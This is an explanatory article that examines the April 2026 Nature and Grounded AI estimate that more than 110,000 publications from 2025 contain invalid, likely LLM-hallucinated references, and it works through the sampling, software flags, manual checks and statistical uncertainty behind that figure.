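# The Nature and Grounded AI estimate of invalid references in papers from 2025

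## What did Nature and Grounded AI report?

In April 2026, the news team of the journal Nature and Grounded AI, a British company that sells citation-checking software, estimated that more than 110,000 scholarly publications from 2025 contain at least one reference to a work that does not seem to exist. Naddaf and Quill (2026) presented the estimate in a news feature, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*. About 7 million journal articles, books and conference papers appeared in 2025, so the estimate is roughly 1.6% of the total. The suspected source is large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, which researchers increasingly use to search the literature, write manuscripts and format bibliographies.

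### The dental paper

Early in 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who works on detecting fabricated papers, that a paper in the International Dental Journal had cited one of his publications. His research rarely involves dentistry, and he did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint (a manuscript shared before peer review) that he had posted online in 2021 and never formally published. But the reference named Nature as the journal, and its DOI, the code that should link to the cited work, did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac immediately suspected that an AI had made the reference up.

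*Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices* (Duane, Ashley and Larkin, 2026) cites a real preprint as its reference 11 but gives a false journal name. The preprint, *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021), collects strange substitutes for standard technical terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", and reports that they were concentrated in one Elsevier computing journal. The reference has the correct authors and year but omits the second half of the title ("Evidence of critical issues affecting established journals").

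The paper by Duane and his co-authors tests whether ChatGPT can estimate the carbon footprint of a dental practice. It compares the results of three ways of prompting ChatGPT with those of an existing spreadsheet. With a structured prompt, the two totals were almost the same, at 32.86 and 32.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The comparison doesn't rely on reference 11, which is cited in the introduction for a sentence about how ChatGPT may overlook less-cited datasets or leave out whole categories of environmental information. One paragraph earlier, Duane and his co-authors warn that such tools can produce "hallucinated references – fabricating sources that do not exist". Cabanac and colleagues had already listed the citation of non-existent literature among the questionable features of dubious papers in 2021.

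Cabanac reported the reference in January on PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published papers, and a correction in March replaced it with a reference to the preprint. Brett Duane, a public-dental-health researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Nature that the authors had used ChatGPT to help find potentially relevant references, "which were all independently reviewed and verified". Duane said the Cabanac reference was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion", which had slipped in during drafting and did not affect the paper's conclusions. The point about the conclusions looks right, given where the reference appears in the paper, but the claim that every reference was verified is harder to accept, since following the DOI would have exposed this one.

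The preprint dates from July 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and is about odd wording in a computing journal. Unless the correction changed the sentence in the introduction as well as the journal name, that sentence now cites a real work that cannot be evidence for it.

### References, DOIs and indexes

A reference should lead the reader from a claim to the evidence for it. *Confabulated references in the age of AI*, an article on the biomedical literature, describes how a fictitious reference breaks this chain of evidence and does more damage if other scientists or clinicians rely on it. References also give researchers credit. Universities and funders look at how often other researchers cite a person's work, so a wrong reference can deprive someone of a citation or give them one they did not earn.

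Every entry in a reference list identifies a work by its metadata: the authors, title, journal, year, volume and pages, and often a DOI (digital object identifier). A DOI is a permanent code, made of a prefix for the publisher and a suffix for the item, and it should resolve to one publication even if the publisher moves the web page. Most scholarly publishers register their DOIs with Crossref, a registry where they also deposit each publication's metadata and often its whole reference list. Investigators can query this registry, as Cabanac and colleagues did for the *Tortured phrases* preprint to get the DOIs of everything in 28 volumes of the journal they suspected.

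Indexes such as Google Scholar, Scopus and Web of Science also use reference lists. They match each entry to a record of the cited work, then use the matches to count citations and send alerts like the one Cabanac received. A match doesn't verify that the reference is correct. Google Scholar evidently connected the dental paper's reference to Cabanac despite the false journal name, and Cabanac himself noticed that something was wrong. In other cases, bad metadata prevents a match, and the real authors don't get credit for the citation.

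A DOI alone does not show whether a reference is genuine. *The fake citation landscape*, by Grounded AI's co-founder Nick Morley, gives two examples. One reference, to an article on thyroid nodules, has a working DOI that leads to a different article, and the article it describes does not appear to exist. Another cites a real clinical trial on tooth bleaching but gives an invalid DOI. Morley notes that a typing error or a fault in text conversion can cause an invalid DOI as easily as AI can, and that DOIs sometimes become obsolete.

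LLMs can produce invalid references because they generate text by predicting what is likely to come next, rather than by looking it up in an index. Researchers call plausible but false output a hallucination. A hallucinated reference looks like a real entry but cites a publication that does not exist.

### The finding

Grounded AI drew a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025 and ranked them with its software, and Nature's journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of these they confirmed at least one invalid reference, meaning a reference to a publication that did not seem to exist. If that rate holds across the academic literature, Naddaf and Quill write, more than 110,000 of the 7 million or so scholarly publications of 2025 contain invalid references. They call this a rough estimate, and the arithmetic is no more than a proportion:

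$$\frac{65}{4{,}000} \times 7{,}000{,}000 = 113{,}750$$

The sample was somewhat larger than 4,000, which lowers the result a little, and the total of 7 million is a round number. The published figure is "more than 110,000".

All the sampled publications came from five large publishers: Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. Springer Nature publishes Nature, but the feature states that Nature's news team is editorially independent of the company. The results give no sign of favour, since the analysis found no clear trend across publishers and each of the five had more than five publications with references that the manual checks could not validate. Grounded AI, based in Stevenage, sells reference screening to publishers, so a large number is good for its business. The result is protected from this interest because, although the company decided which publications looked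 worst, the journalists reached the count of 65 through their own checks.

Nature published the feature online on 1 April 2026 as *Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature. What can be done?* (2026), then printed it under a different headline in its 2 April issue (volume 652, pages 26 to 29). Two similar audits followed in May, and their dates and numbers are easy to confuse with those of Nature's estimate. One was a letter to The Lancet by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), a news report of 7 May on that letter, dates Nature's finding to April.

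The other audit of May 2026, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four repositories and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. That figure counts references, while Nature's 110,000 counts publications, each of them once, however many invalid references it has. The number per paper can vary widely. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the problem papers in his group's data had only one or two fabricated references, but he also described a paper in which 18 of 30 appeared to be fabricated. Dividing 146,932 by 110,000 would not give the number of invented references per paper, because the two estimates cover different bodies of literature.

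### Invalid, fabricated, hallucinated

People often summarize the finding by saying that AI fabricated references in 110,000 papers. That statement combines three claims, some better supported than others.

A reference is *invalid* if somebody searched for the publication and could not find it. Nature's journalists tested for this, and their manual check could not establish anything more. A *fabricated* reference is one that a person or a machine made up, not just a garbled version of a real one. A *hallucinated* reference is one that a language model made up. A reference list does not show how its entries were produced, so calling a reference fabricated or hallucinated requires other evidence.

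The Cabanac reference shows that an AI can produce an invalid reference even when the cited work exists. Naddaf and Quill reasonably call the reference invalid, because there is no such article in Nature, and a co-author has said that it came from an LLM. But it is not a fabrication in the strict sense, because there is a real preprint with nearly the same title, which anyone who searched for the title would probably find.

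*Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (Retraction Watch, 2025) describes a November 2025 case involving a pharmaceutical-sciences paper that criticised PubPeer and similar platforms as open to misuse. Its reference list credited Retraction Watch's co-founder, Ivan Oransky, with an article he had not written. The reference was fabricated, not just garbled. We can't tell from the entry alone whether a chatbot or a person composed it, though the rise in such reports alongside ChatGPT makes it natural to suspect a chatbot.

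Invented references are also older than ChatGPT. Cabanac and colleagues wrote in 2021 that academic tricksters were reusing programs such as SCIgen, which assembles nonsense computer-science papers, to obtain fake publications and citations. The fact that a cited work doesn't exist therefore doesn't prove that an LLM invented the reference. Kathryn Weber-Boer, director of scientometrics at the research-data company Digital Science, told Nature that human and machine errors "can often overlap".

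The argument that AI is responsible for the invalid references in the 65 publications rests mainly on the kind of error. Morley told Nature that the citation problems of 2025 differ from those his team found before LLMs spread, and Grounded AI's ranking gave weight to mistakes typical of AI-written papers. This is decent evidence about the group as a whole, but it doesn't show where any particular reference came from. It also comes from the company, while the journalists checked only whether the references existed.

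Naddaf and Quill keep to these distinctions more closely than most retellings do. They give the number 110,000 once, in a conditional sentence, as a count of publications with "invalid references". They are vaguer about how many publications have invalid references produced by AI. The summary under the headline gives "tens of thousands", qualified by "might", and the body of the article gives "at least tens of thousands", qualified by "probably". The two figures are compatible, since AI could have produced most of the invalid references but not all. Retraction Watch repeated the cautious version in May.

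Grounded AI's co-founder, Morley (2026), gave a much higher estimate of "hundreds of thousands of papers affected in 2025 with hallucinated citation issues" in *Large scale hallucinated citation problem in published literature*, a post of 3 April on a forum for software developers. The manual checks cannot yield a number that large. Even if all 100 of the publications that Nature examined had contained an invalid reference, the same scaling would give about 175,000. Reaching 200,000 would take about 114 affected publications in the sample, so Morley's figure must include some that the software flagged but nobody at Nature checked. Naddaf and Quill mention a few hundred more publications in the sample with some risk of hallucinated citations, and expect that further checking would have confirmed some of them, but they did not add these to the count.

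## How was the estimate made?

Grounded AI did the sampling and ranking, and Nature's journalists then did the manual check. Each step limited what could be found in the next.

### The sample

Naddaf and Quill report that Grounded AI drew its random sample of more than 4,000 publications from Europe PMC and Crossref. Europe PMC is a repository of open-access biomedical articles, so the company could work with the full text. Crossref covers all fields but holds metadata instead of articles, so there the company relied on the deposited reference lists. Errors in converting a paper's references into these lists can make a correct reference look wrong. Naddaf and Quill do not say how many publications came from each source, so it is hard to tell how far the sample leans towards biomedicine.

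Grounded AI grouped publications by publisher and month, then drew the same number at random from each group, a method called stratified sampling. Five publishers and twelve months make 60 groups, so a total sample of slightly more than 4,000 means 67 or 68 publications from each group and roughly 800 from each publisher.

Equal quotas make the publishers easier to compare and stop one busy month from dominating the result. However, the sample does not represent the five companies' overall output. Elsevier publishes far more papers than Sage, yet each accounts for a fifth of the sample.

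The sample included journal papers, book chapters and conference proceedings, and it covered all the subject areas in which the five publishers are active. Journal papers alone would have been a poor basis for the estimate, which also covers books and conference papers.

### What the software flagged

Grounded AI's tool, Veracity, searches scholarly databases and the web for an exact match to each reference. If it finds none, it looks for the closest match, so that it can compare the reference with a real record and identify which details disagree.

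Veracity sorts these disagreements by seriousness. It counts a mismatched title or DOI, missing authors and an incorrect journal as major issues. Naddaf and Quill also mention a class of less serious issues but do not list them. In *The fake citation landscape*, Morley shows errors that the same tool found in published work, including an incorrect journal. A reference to a 2015 paper by Kramer and Boelk, on conflict in the families of hospice patients, names a journal of social work, but the paper appeared in the Journal of Pain and Symptom Management. A reader could still find the paper despite the error.

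The tool treated one kind of failure as especially serious: a cited work that it could not find although the work should have been easy to find, for instance because scholarly databases index the journal in question. There is a sound reason for this rule. A failed search is evidence that a work doesn't exist only to the extent that the search would have found a real one. Suppose that a search misses a genuine work with probability $m$, and never turns up a work that doesn't exist. Bayes' rule then gives

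$$\frac{P(\text{no such work} \mid \text{not found})}{P(\text{real work} \mid \text{not found})} = \frac{P(\text{no such work})}{P(\text{real work})} \times \frac{1}{m}$$

If the search misses one genuine article in 100, as it might for a well-indexed journal, a failed search makes the odds that the article doesn't exist 100 times higher. If it misses half of genuine articles, as it might for a small journal with no online index, the odds only double. These numbers are illustrative, and the feature doesn't describe Veracity doing this calculation, but the rule follows the same logic.

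In an example from Morley, an article in a Springer journal cites "Momentum-space topology in materials", by T. Holder and others, as a paper in volume 12 of Nature Communications. A physicist named Tobias Holder has published there on related topics, so a specialist reading the reference list would probably not question the entry. But Morley found no such paper in Nature Communications, which is easy to search, and no close match for the title on Google.

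### The risk score

Grounded AI then gave each publication a risk score to help decide which ones to check first. The score depended on how many of the publication's references had major issues and how likely it was that AI had produced those issues. The company judged that likelihood from a separate analysis of 20,000 papers it had generated with two AI models.

The score rises with the number of bad references, so a publication with eight of them will tend to rank above a publication with one. That is a sensible way to find the worst cases, but it is less good for finding typical ones if invented references mostly turn up singly in otherwise ordinary lists. Zhao and colleagues found roughly that pattern in their sample of PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references matched nothing rose by 1.43 percentage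 points, while the share in which half or more matched nothing rose by only 0.018 points. A paper with one invented reference among 60 real ones could easily have fallen outside the top 100 that people at Nature saw.

The score also depended on how closely the errors resembled those made by AI. An author who made mistakes by hand, of kinds that language models rarely make, would get a lower score for the same number of mistakes. The top 100 publications that the journalists saw were therefore selected partly for looking like the work of a chatbot, so one can't use the mix of errors among them to work out what share of all invalid references comes from AI.

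Naddaf and Quill say that the software's score combined the number of issues with the likelihood of AI, but they do not say how, or whether the score allowed for the length of the reference list. The length could matter quite a lot, because a review article with 300 references has many more chances of a false flag than a short report with 20. Without some correction, papers with long lists would tend to rank higher.

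### The manual check

For the 100 publications with the highest scores, the journalists checked references in a fixed order, which the feature shows as a flowchart. They started with the link or DOI in the reference. If it led to the cited publication, they accepted the reference. If it didn't, they searched the web, and if that failed too, they searched the archive of the journal named in the reference. They classed the reference as invalid if the article wasn't in the archive either. The flowchart also has a branch for archives they couldn't check.

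The checks are ordered from quickest to most conclusive. A dead DOI proves little on its own. A failed web search is better evidence, but search engines miss things. A journal's archive lists nearly everything the journal has published, and the reference shows where to look in it. Morley gives the example of a supposed article by Maignan and Ferrell in the Journal of Strategic Marketing, volume 30, issue 2, pages 101 to 120. Anyone can open that issue and check whether the article is there. He calls checking the archive the most effective way to disprove a journal reference, but warns about translations and less accessible journals.

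The information scientists Badalova and Mayr (2026) give similar advice in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. They tested five other reference checkers and concluded that a person should follow up the checkers' warnings by comparing the DOI, title, authors and publication venue. Nature's procedure covers the DOI and venue, and a web search will normally use the title, but there is no separate step for the authors.

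That gap makes the test narrower than the software's. One of Morley's examples is a reference that cites a real 2017 paper on human fat cells in the journal Diabetes but lists three researchers who did not write it. Missing or wrong authors may well raise a publication's risk score, but a journalist who searched for the title would find a real paper in the right journal. The reference to the hospice paper would probably pass too, because the journalist would search the web before the journal archive and find the article under its true journal.

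It isn't entirely clear how strictly the journalists applied the word "found". Naddaf and Quill call the Cabanac reference in the dental paper invalid, but a web search would probably have led to the real preprint, and the reference would then not count as invalid on a literal reading of the flowchart. Perhaps the journalists counted a work as found only if it broadly matched the entry, or perhaps they used "invalid" more loosely for the dental paper than in the count. On the literal reading, the count includes only references with no recognisable original and leaves out many garbled references to real work.

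### 65, 22 and 13

Of the top 100 publications, 65 had a confirmed invalid reference and 22 had suspicious references that pointed to genuine publications. The remaining 13 were unclear.

The 22 were false alarms, even though they came from the top of the ranking, where the software's evidence should have been strongest. Naddaf and Quill trace some of these errors to differences in how journals format references, which can prevent a tool from recognising a real work. Without the manual check, the count would have wrongly included at least a fifth of the top 100.

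There were at least two kinds of unclear cases. Some publications cited articles supposedly published in regional journals in languages other than English. A failed search is weak evidence that such an article does not exist, because a small journal may have no online archive and a reference may give a translated title that does not match the original. Zhao and colleagues list non-English journals and media outlets among the sources that cause false positives and often require manual checking. Other publications had references whose details did not match a real work but could plausibly have been human errors. In those cases, the journalists could not tell whether an author had carelessly cited a real paper or the paper had never existed.

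Nature left all 13 out of the count. This cautious choice makes the 65 easier to defend, but it may also miss more of the fake references that cite obscure journals. If a language model invents an article in an obscure Portuguese-language journal, this procedure is unlikely to confirm that the reference is invalid, whereas an invented article in Nature Communications is much easier to expose.

The feature gives the result by publication only. It does not say how many invalid references the journalists found in all, or how many publications had just one.

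It also doesn't give a figure for each publisher, and reports only that each had more than five unverifiable cases. An even split of the 65 confirmed publications would give each publisher 13, but "more than five" also allows a very uneven split. If four publishers had six each, the fifth would have had 41. The reported absence of a clear trend makes a split that uneven very unlikely. Moderate differences are still possible, since they would be hard to distinguish from chance in samples of about 800 publications per publisher, with perhaps a dozen confirmed cases in each.

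### From 65 to 110,000

The last step was to scale up from the sample. A sample of exactly 4,000 gives a rate of 1.63% and an estimate of about 114,000, slightly above the published figure.

Naddaf and Quill do not publish the exact sample size, but their other figures narrow it down. The estimate exceeds 110,000 only if the sample had fewer than about 4,137 publications. A sample of about 4,100, for example, gives a rate of 1.59% and an estimate of about 111,000. If the equal quotas were met exactly, with every publisher supplying the same number of publications in every month, the sample size must be a multiple of 60. Only 4,020 and 4,080 fit, which give estimates of about 113,000 and 112,000. All of these sample sizes are inferred from the published figures and depend on the total of 7 million publications, which is approximate. With 7.2 million, a sample of up to 4,254 would still give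 an estimate above 110,000.

Each publication in the sample represents about 1,700 in the literature as a whole, so one more confirmed case would have raised the estimate by that amount. If all 13 unclear publications had been confirmed to contain invalid references, the estimate would have been about 22,000 higher, at roughly 133,000.

The calculation also assumes that all references were genuine in the publications the journalists did not check. They checked about one in 40 of the sample, which left 4,000 or so unchecked. The assumption can't be quite right, because the software found some risk of hallucinated citations in a few hundred of those. The 65 is therefore a minimum for the sample. The total for the whole literature may not be a minimum, because it also depends on whether publications outside the sample resemble those inside it.

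The estimate depends as much on the figure of 7 million as on the figure of 65, and the feature names no source for the 7 million. *The State of Papers, Retractions, and Preprints* (2025), an analysis of Crossref's records, reports 10.12 million scholarly publications for 2024. At the rate of about 1.6% from the sample of 4,100, that many publications would include about 160,000 with invalid references. The figure of 7 million is presumably based on a narrower definition of a publication. The rate does not change with the definition, so it is safer to quote.

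An outsider cannot repeat the analysis from the feature alone, because the feature omits the exact sample size, the scoring formula, the list of the 100 publications and the references that failed. Morley's post of 3 April supplies none of these. His article on fake citations links to individual publications from all five companies, several of them from 2025, but does not say whether any belonged to the sample. The publishers seem to know more than the feature reports. Spokespeople for all five told Nature they intended to investigate the flagged publications, and Taylor & Francis said its ethics and integrity team was already looking into some of them.

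## How can an invented reference be told from an ordinary mistake?

Researchers made many mistakes in their references before they used language models. They misspelled names, gave wrong years and journal titles, and copied DOIs incorrectly. They also gave accurate references to real works that did not support the claims they were cited for.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) distinguishes citation errors from quotation errors. A citation error is technical, such as a wrong page number, while a quotation error misrepresents the content of the source. The review measured only quotation errors. It pooled 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations in the medical literature and found that 16.9% were wrong. About half of the errors were major. One major error was a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome that cited sources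 that did not mention the syndrome. One minor error was a reference to 42 patients where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate stayed flat from the 1980s to 2022.

Psychology looks much the same. Cobb, Crumly and colleagues (2024), in *The problem of miscitation in psychological science*, checked 3,347 claims in 89 articles. They found that 9.5% completely mischaracterised the cited work and another 9.3% left out nuance.

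A higher figure for medicine is still being cited. Topaz and colleagues, whose Lancet letter is quoted in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, wrote in 2026 that about one in four references in medical articles contains errors. That looks like the 25.4% that *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) estimated for quotation errors. When Jergas and Baethge's newer analysis adjusts for authors quoting the same reference more than once, the same 28 studies give 17.0%.

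These rates cannot serve as a baseline for Nature's 1.6% because they are based on quotations, whereas Nature counted publications. A misquoted source also passes Nature's check because it exists. Misquotation is evidently far more common than invention, but a reader can at least open the misquoted source and see the problem.

Imaginary sources are not new either. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, a review of such error studies, opens with a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of The New England Journal of Medicine, that cited sources are "occasionally even imaginary". The warning does not indicate how common they were.

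### Five kinds of bad reference

Morley collected examples of bad references from published papers. The table sorts five of them by what is wrong, and its last column shows whether each is invalid under Nature's rule, which counts a reference as invalid only if the cited work cannot be found.

| Fault | Example | What a check finds | Invalid under Nature's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Jamaldeen and others on hearing loss in kidney disease, Journal of Nephrology, 2022 | No such article | Yes |
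| Real DOI, false reference | Zhang and others on thyroid nodules, Cancer Cytopathology, 2020 | The DOI leads to a different article, and the one described does not seem to exist | Yes |
| Real paper, bad DOI | Miranda and others on sensitivity after tooth bleaching, Clinical Oral Investigations, 2022 | The trial is real, but the DOI is invalid | No |
| Real paper, wrong authors | Gofflot, Chartoire, Vasseur and others on human fat cells, Diabetes, 2017 | Guénantin, Briand, Capel and others wrote the paper | No |
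| Real paper, wrong journal | Kramer and Boelk on conflict in hospice families, 2015 | The paper appeared in a different journal | No |

A typo can break a DOI, and a careless author can easily name the wrong journal. The thyroid reference is much harder to produce by accident, because its DOI belongs to an existing article but its title and page numbers don't match any article.

The names in the fat-cell reference suggest that it is more than a slip. Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur are real researchers who appear together, in that order, on a 2007 paper in Cell about gene expression in the brain. The reference attaches their names to a different real paper. Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, calls references that combine fragments of genuine publications "Frankenstein" citations.

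Whether the fat-cell reference counts as invented depends on the definition. Under Nature's rule it does not, since the paper exists. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, accept a reference as genuine only if a real publication closely matches both its title and its authors, so they would class the fat-cell reference as fabricated. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checkers, uses a still wider definition, in which a reference is hallucinated if no source matches all the essential fields, including venue and year. That would cover the hospice reference too. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, would call both references "minor" hallucinations, because the intended papers exist, and keep "major" for references with no matching work.

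The definition used can change a count by more than half. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) searched the reference lists of computing-education papers published between 2021 and April 2026 and confirmed 30 hallucinated references. Thirteen of these matched no publication at all. The other 17 combined a real title with false details, always including at least one false author. Nature's rule, applied literally, would count only the 13, because searching for the other 17 titles would turn up real papers.

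### The Schleider reference

Naddaf and Quill examine one invented reference in detail to show how convincing such references can be. An AI generated it in a 2025 experiment, apparently the one in which Linardon and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write literature reviews on mental health. The reference is to a nonexistent 2022 article attributed to Schleider, Abel and Weisz, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in volume 18 of the Annual Review of Clinical Psychology, pages 351 to 378.

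Jessica Schleider would be an obvious person to write it. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (Schleider, 2026) lists single-session interventions (treatments that take one sitting) among her research interests and names John Weisz as her doctoral supervisor at Harvard. *Implicit theories and youth mental health problems* (Schleider, Abel and Weisz, 2015) pooled studies of how young people's beliefs about themselves relate to their mental health. The model thus listed three real co-authors in their real order but gave them a different subject, much as in the fat-cell reference.

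The title uses the field's vocabulary, and "current status and future directions" would suit almost any review article. The journal is also plausible, since in 2025 it published a real review of 24 earlier reviews on the subject, *Single-Session Interventions for Mental Health Problems and Service Engagement*. A hurried checker who searched for the invented title could well find this review and mistake it for the cited work.

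The numbers are plausible too. The contents page of Annual Reviews' *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* (2022) shows that volume 18 appeared in 2022, and 28 pages is a reasonable length for a review. The DOI starts with the publisher's prefix and an abbreviation of the journal's name, like the journal's genuine DOIs, but it does not resolve.

A psychologist could recognise nearly every part of the Schleider reference and still mistake it for a real one. No single publication has its authors, title and pages, so correcting one detail would not fix it. The hospice reference contains an ordinary mistake, because only the journal is wrong and all the other details lead to the same paper.

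Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, similarly contrasts writing "Smtih" for "Smith", which leaves the work easy to identify, with citing a paper that doesn't exist. Ansari classified 100 hallucinated references from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and reports that every one combined several faults. This is largely because Ansari, who did all the coding alone, gave each reference both a primary and a secondary category, which guaranteed at least two. One of the categories, a title that merely sounds right, is hardly a separate fault. More usefully, Ansari found that about a third of the references carried a working link or identifier for an unrelated paper, which is difficult to explain as a typing error.

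### The 20,000 synthetic papers

To estimate how likely it was that an AI had produced a given error, Grounded AI needed a collection of errors whose origin it knew. It therefore used two AI models to generate 20,000 synthetic papers and identified the most common types of citation error in them. The company used the results in its risk scores for real publications.

Naddaf and Quill do not name the two models or list the errors, but other experiments suggest what the errors probably were. When GPT-4o cited real works for Linardon and colleagues, it got 38% of the DOIs wrong, about 30% of the volume and page numbers, and about 15% of the authors, titles and journals. It also gave DOIs for 33 invented works, and 21 of those DOIs were valid but led to unrelated articles. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) summarizes earlier tests with a similar pattern,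 in which titles are the most accurate field and DOIs the least.

The difficulty is that an error can be common in AI-written papers without being distinctive of them. Let $e$ be the type of error in a faulty reference. The odds that an AI made it are

$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid e)}{P(\text{human} \mid e)} = \frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{human})} \times \frac{P(e \mid \text{AI})}{P(e \mid \text{human})}$$

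The synthetic papers can supply only $P(e \mid \text{AI})$, the share of AI errors that are of this type. The odds that an AI was responsible depend just as much on how often people make the same error, and on how many faulty references come from AI. Suppose, using made-up percentages, that wrong DOIs make up 40% of AI errors and 20% of human ones. Finding a wrong DOI then only doubles the odds that an AI was responsible. If a working DOI on a non-existent article makes up 10% of AI errors and 0.1% of human ones, finding one multiplies the odds by 100. The most frequent AI error may therefore be a poor clue. Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science told Nature that AI invents DOIs for genuine references as well as fabricated ones, and people were getting DOIs wrong long before AI did.

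The models wrote the synthetic papers from start to finish, but many researchers use a language model for only one step, such as formatting an existing reference list. Naddaf and Quill warn that a model given this job can rephrase titles, change DOIs or add new references. The resulting mix of errors may differ from the mix in a wholly synthetic paper, so Grounded AI's catalogue could miss some real AI errors as well as flag some human ones.

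Studies of machine errors don't fully agree on the pattern either. Linardon and colleagues found that authors were the most reliable field in their experiment, but all 17 of the part-real references that Denny and colleagues found had false authors. Some of that difference must come from the search method, because Denny and colleagues looked for references whose titles matched a real paper but whose authors did not.

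### Other causes of the same errors

A reference that resembles AI output may have an innocent explanation, such as translation. If software translates a title into another language and back, the result may match nothing in any database even though the author read the original. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research-integrity director, told Nature that some authors had documented how a problem arose, for example through a translation tool, and shown that the rest of the paper was reliable. But he added that such references more often reflect broader problems with the paper.

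Databases introduce errors of their own. In the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose listed authors did not seem to match the cited paper. The largest group, 229 references, were correct in the published PDF and wrong only in the ACM's data. In one case the name "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar". Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 150 were committee reports and similar documents, which authors cite in many forms. A reference manager, a program that stores and formats references, could import a corrupted record into a new paper even if no one used AI.

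Of the 828 references, 225 had errors in the author list, most often missing names. One cites a brain-imaging study of programmers but omits two of its six authors from the middle of the list. A tired person or a language model could make that mistake. Denny and colleagues did not count incomplete references as hallucinated if the remaining details were correct. They added 239 references whose titles had matched nothing, searched for all 464 by hand, and confirmed 30 as invented, fewer than one in ten.

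Copying is harder to rule out. One of Ansari's 100 references is to a supposed 2022 conference paper called "Neuralrgb-d", and the same false entry appears in the first version of an earlier preprint on endoscopic imaging, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the entry from the preprint and reproduced it, but a person copying the reference from the preprint would have produced the same entry. In that case an AI may well have invented the reference, but the later paper could have been written without one.

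An invented reference can also be a sign that the whole paper is fabricated. Paper mills, which sell authorship of papers, may produce the text with a language model, an older program or hired writers. Naddaf and Quill report that nobody knows how much fabricated papers contribute to the problem.

Morley responds to such doubts by saying that the errors have changed since language models spread. Comparing recent papers with those from earlier years is the right approach, because the older papers show the errors people made on their own, which the synthetic papers do not. Translation tools, database faults and copying all existed before ChatGPT, so they cannot easily explain a new type of error. However, Morley gave Nature no figures for the change. Other auditors have quantified it by subtracting the rate of unmatched references in older papers from the rate in recent ones.

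The results of Denny and colleagues support him on a small scale. Their search went back to 2021, but all 30 hallucinated references were in papers from 2025 and 2026, and only 14 papers were affected. If careless authors had always produced such references at a steady rate, a few should have turned up in the earlier years. The rise did not immediately follow ChatGPT's release in late 2022, since there were no cases from 2023 or 2024. Still, a sudden appearance in 2025 fits growing use of language models much better than it fits any of the older causes.

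A change over time is evidence about the literature as a whole, but Weber-Boer's point that human and machine errors overlap still applies to individual papers, including some of the 13 that the journalists left unclassified. Two of the NeurIPS references contain unfilled placeholders, one of them crediting "Firstname Lastname". Ansari reads this as a failure of the model, but a person filling in a template might leave the same words. For a single reference, the best evidence is usually an account from the authors, such as Duane's statement that the false Cabanac reference came from an LLM's suggestion.

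## How well does the figure of 110,000 hold up?

Chance is the easiest source of error to measure. If Grounded AI had drawn a different 4,100 or so publications from the same five publishers, Nature's journalists would probably have confirmed a few more or a few fewer than 65 cases. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly lie from the observed one. Wilson's formula for the interval works well for small proportions:

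$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of confirmed cases, $n$ is the sample size, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $k = 65$ and $n = 4{,}100$, the formula gives $0.0163 \pm 0.0038$, or roughly 1.2% to 2.0%. Out of 7 million publications, that is about 87,000 to 141,000.

This calculation treats the sample as a simple random one, in which every publication had the same chance of selection. But Grounded AI took equal numbers from publishers of very different sizes. *Streetlight Effect in Post-Publication Peer Review* (2023) reports that Elsevier published 17.4% of the works in OpenAlex, a free scholarly index, and Sage published 2.5%. If the 2025 output had similar proportions, an Elsevier paper was about one-seventh as likely to be selected as a Sage paper. Weighting the five publishers by output would correct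 for this, but it would widen the interval by about a fifth, to roughly 82,000 to 146,000, even if all five had the same rate of invalid references.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. A larger sample would narrow it but would not reduce the other errors, which come from how people checked the sample and what they assumed it represented.

### Publications that nobody checked by hand

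The estimate counts every publication that the journalists did not check as free of invalid references, even the few hundred that Naddaf and Quill say carried some risk of hallucinated citations. The table shows how the estimate would change if there were 300 of these and various shares of them had an invalid reference. The shares are illustrative, since nobody has published a check of these papers.

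| Share of the 300 with an invalid reference | Cases in the sample | Rate | Estimate for 7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 1.6% | 111,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 80 | 2.0% | 137,000 |
| 1 in 5 | 125 | 3.0% | 213,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 215 | 5.2% | 367,000 |

If the proportion is one in five, the rate nearly doubles and the estimate rises far above the top of the confidence interval. This gap in the checking therefore adds more uncertainty to the estimate than chance does.

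One in five seems a plausible guess. The journalists confirmed 65% of the top 100, and the share should be lower further down the ranking, though not necessarily close to zero. Papers with only one or two invented references, which seem to be the most common kind, tend to get low risk scores. Checking even 50 randomly chosen papers from the remainder by hand would have narrowed the range a good deal.

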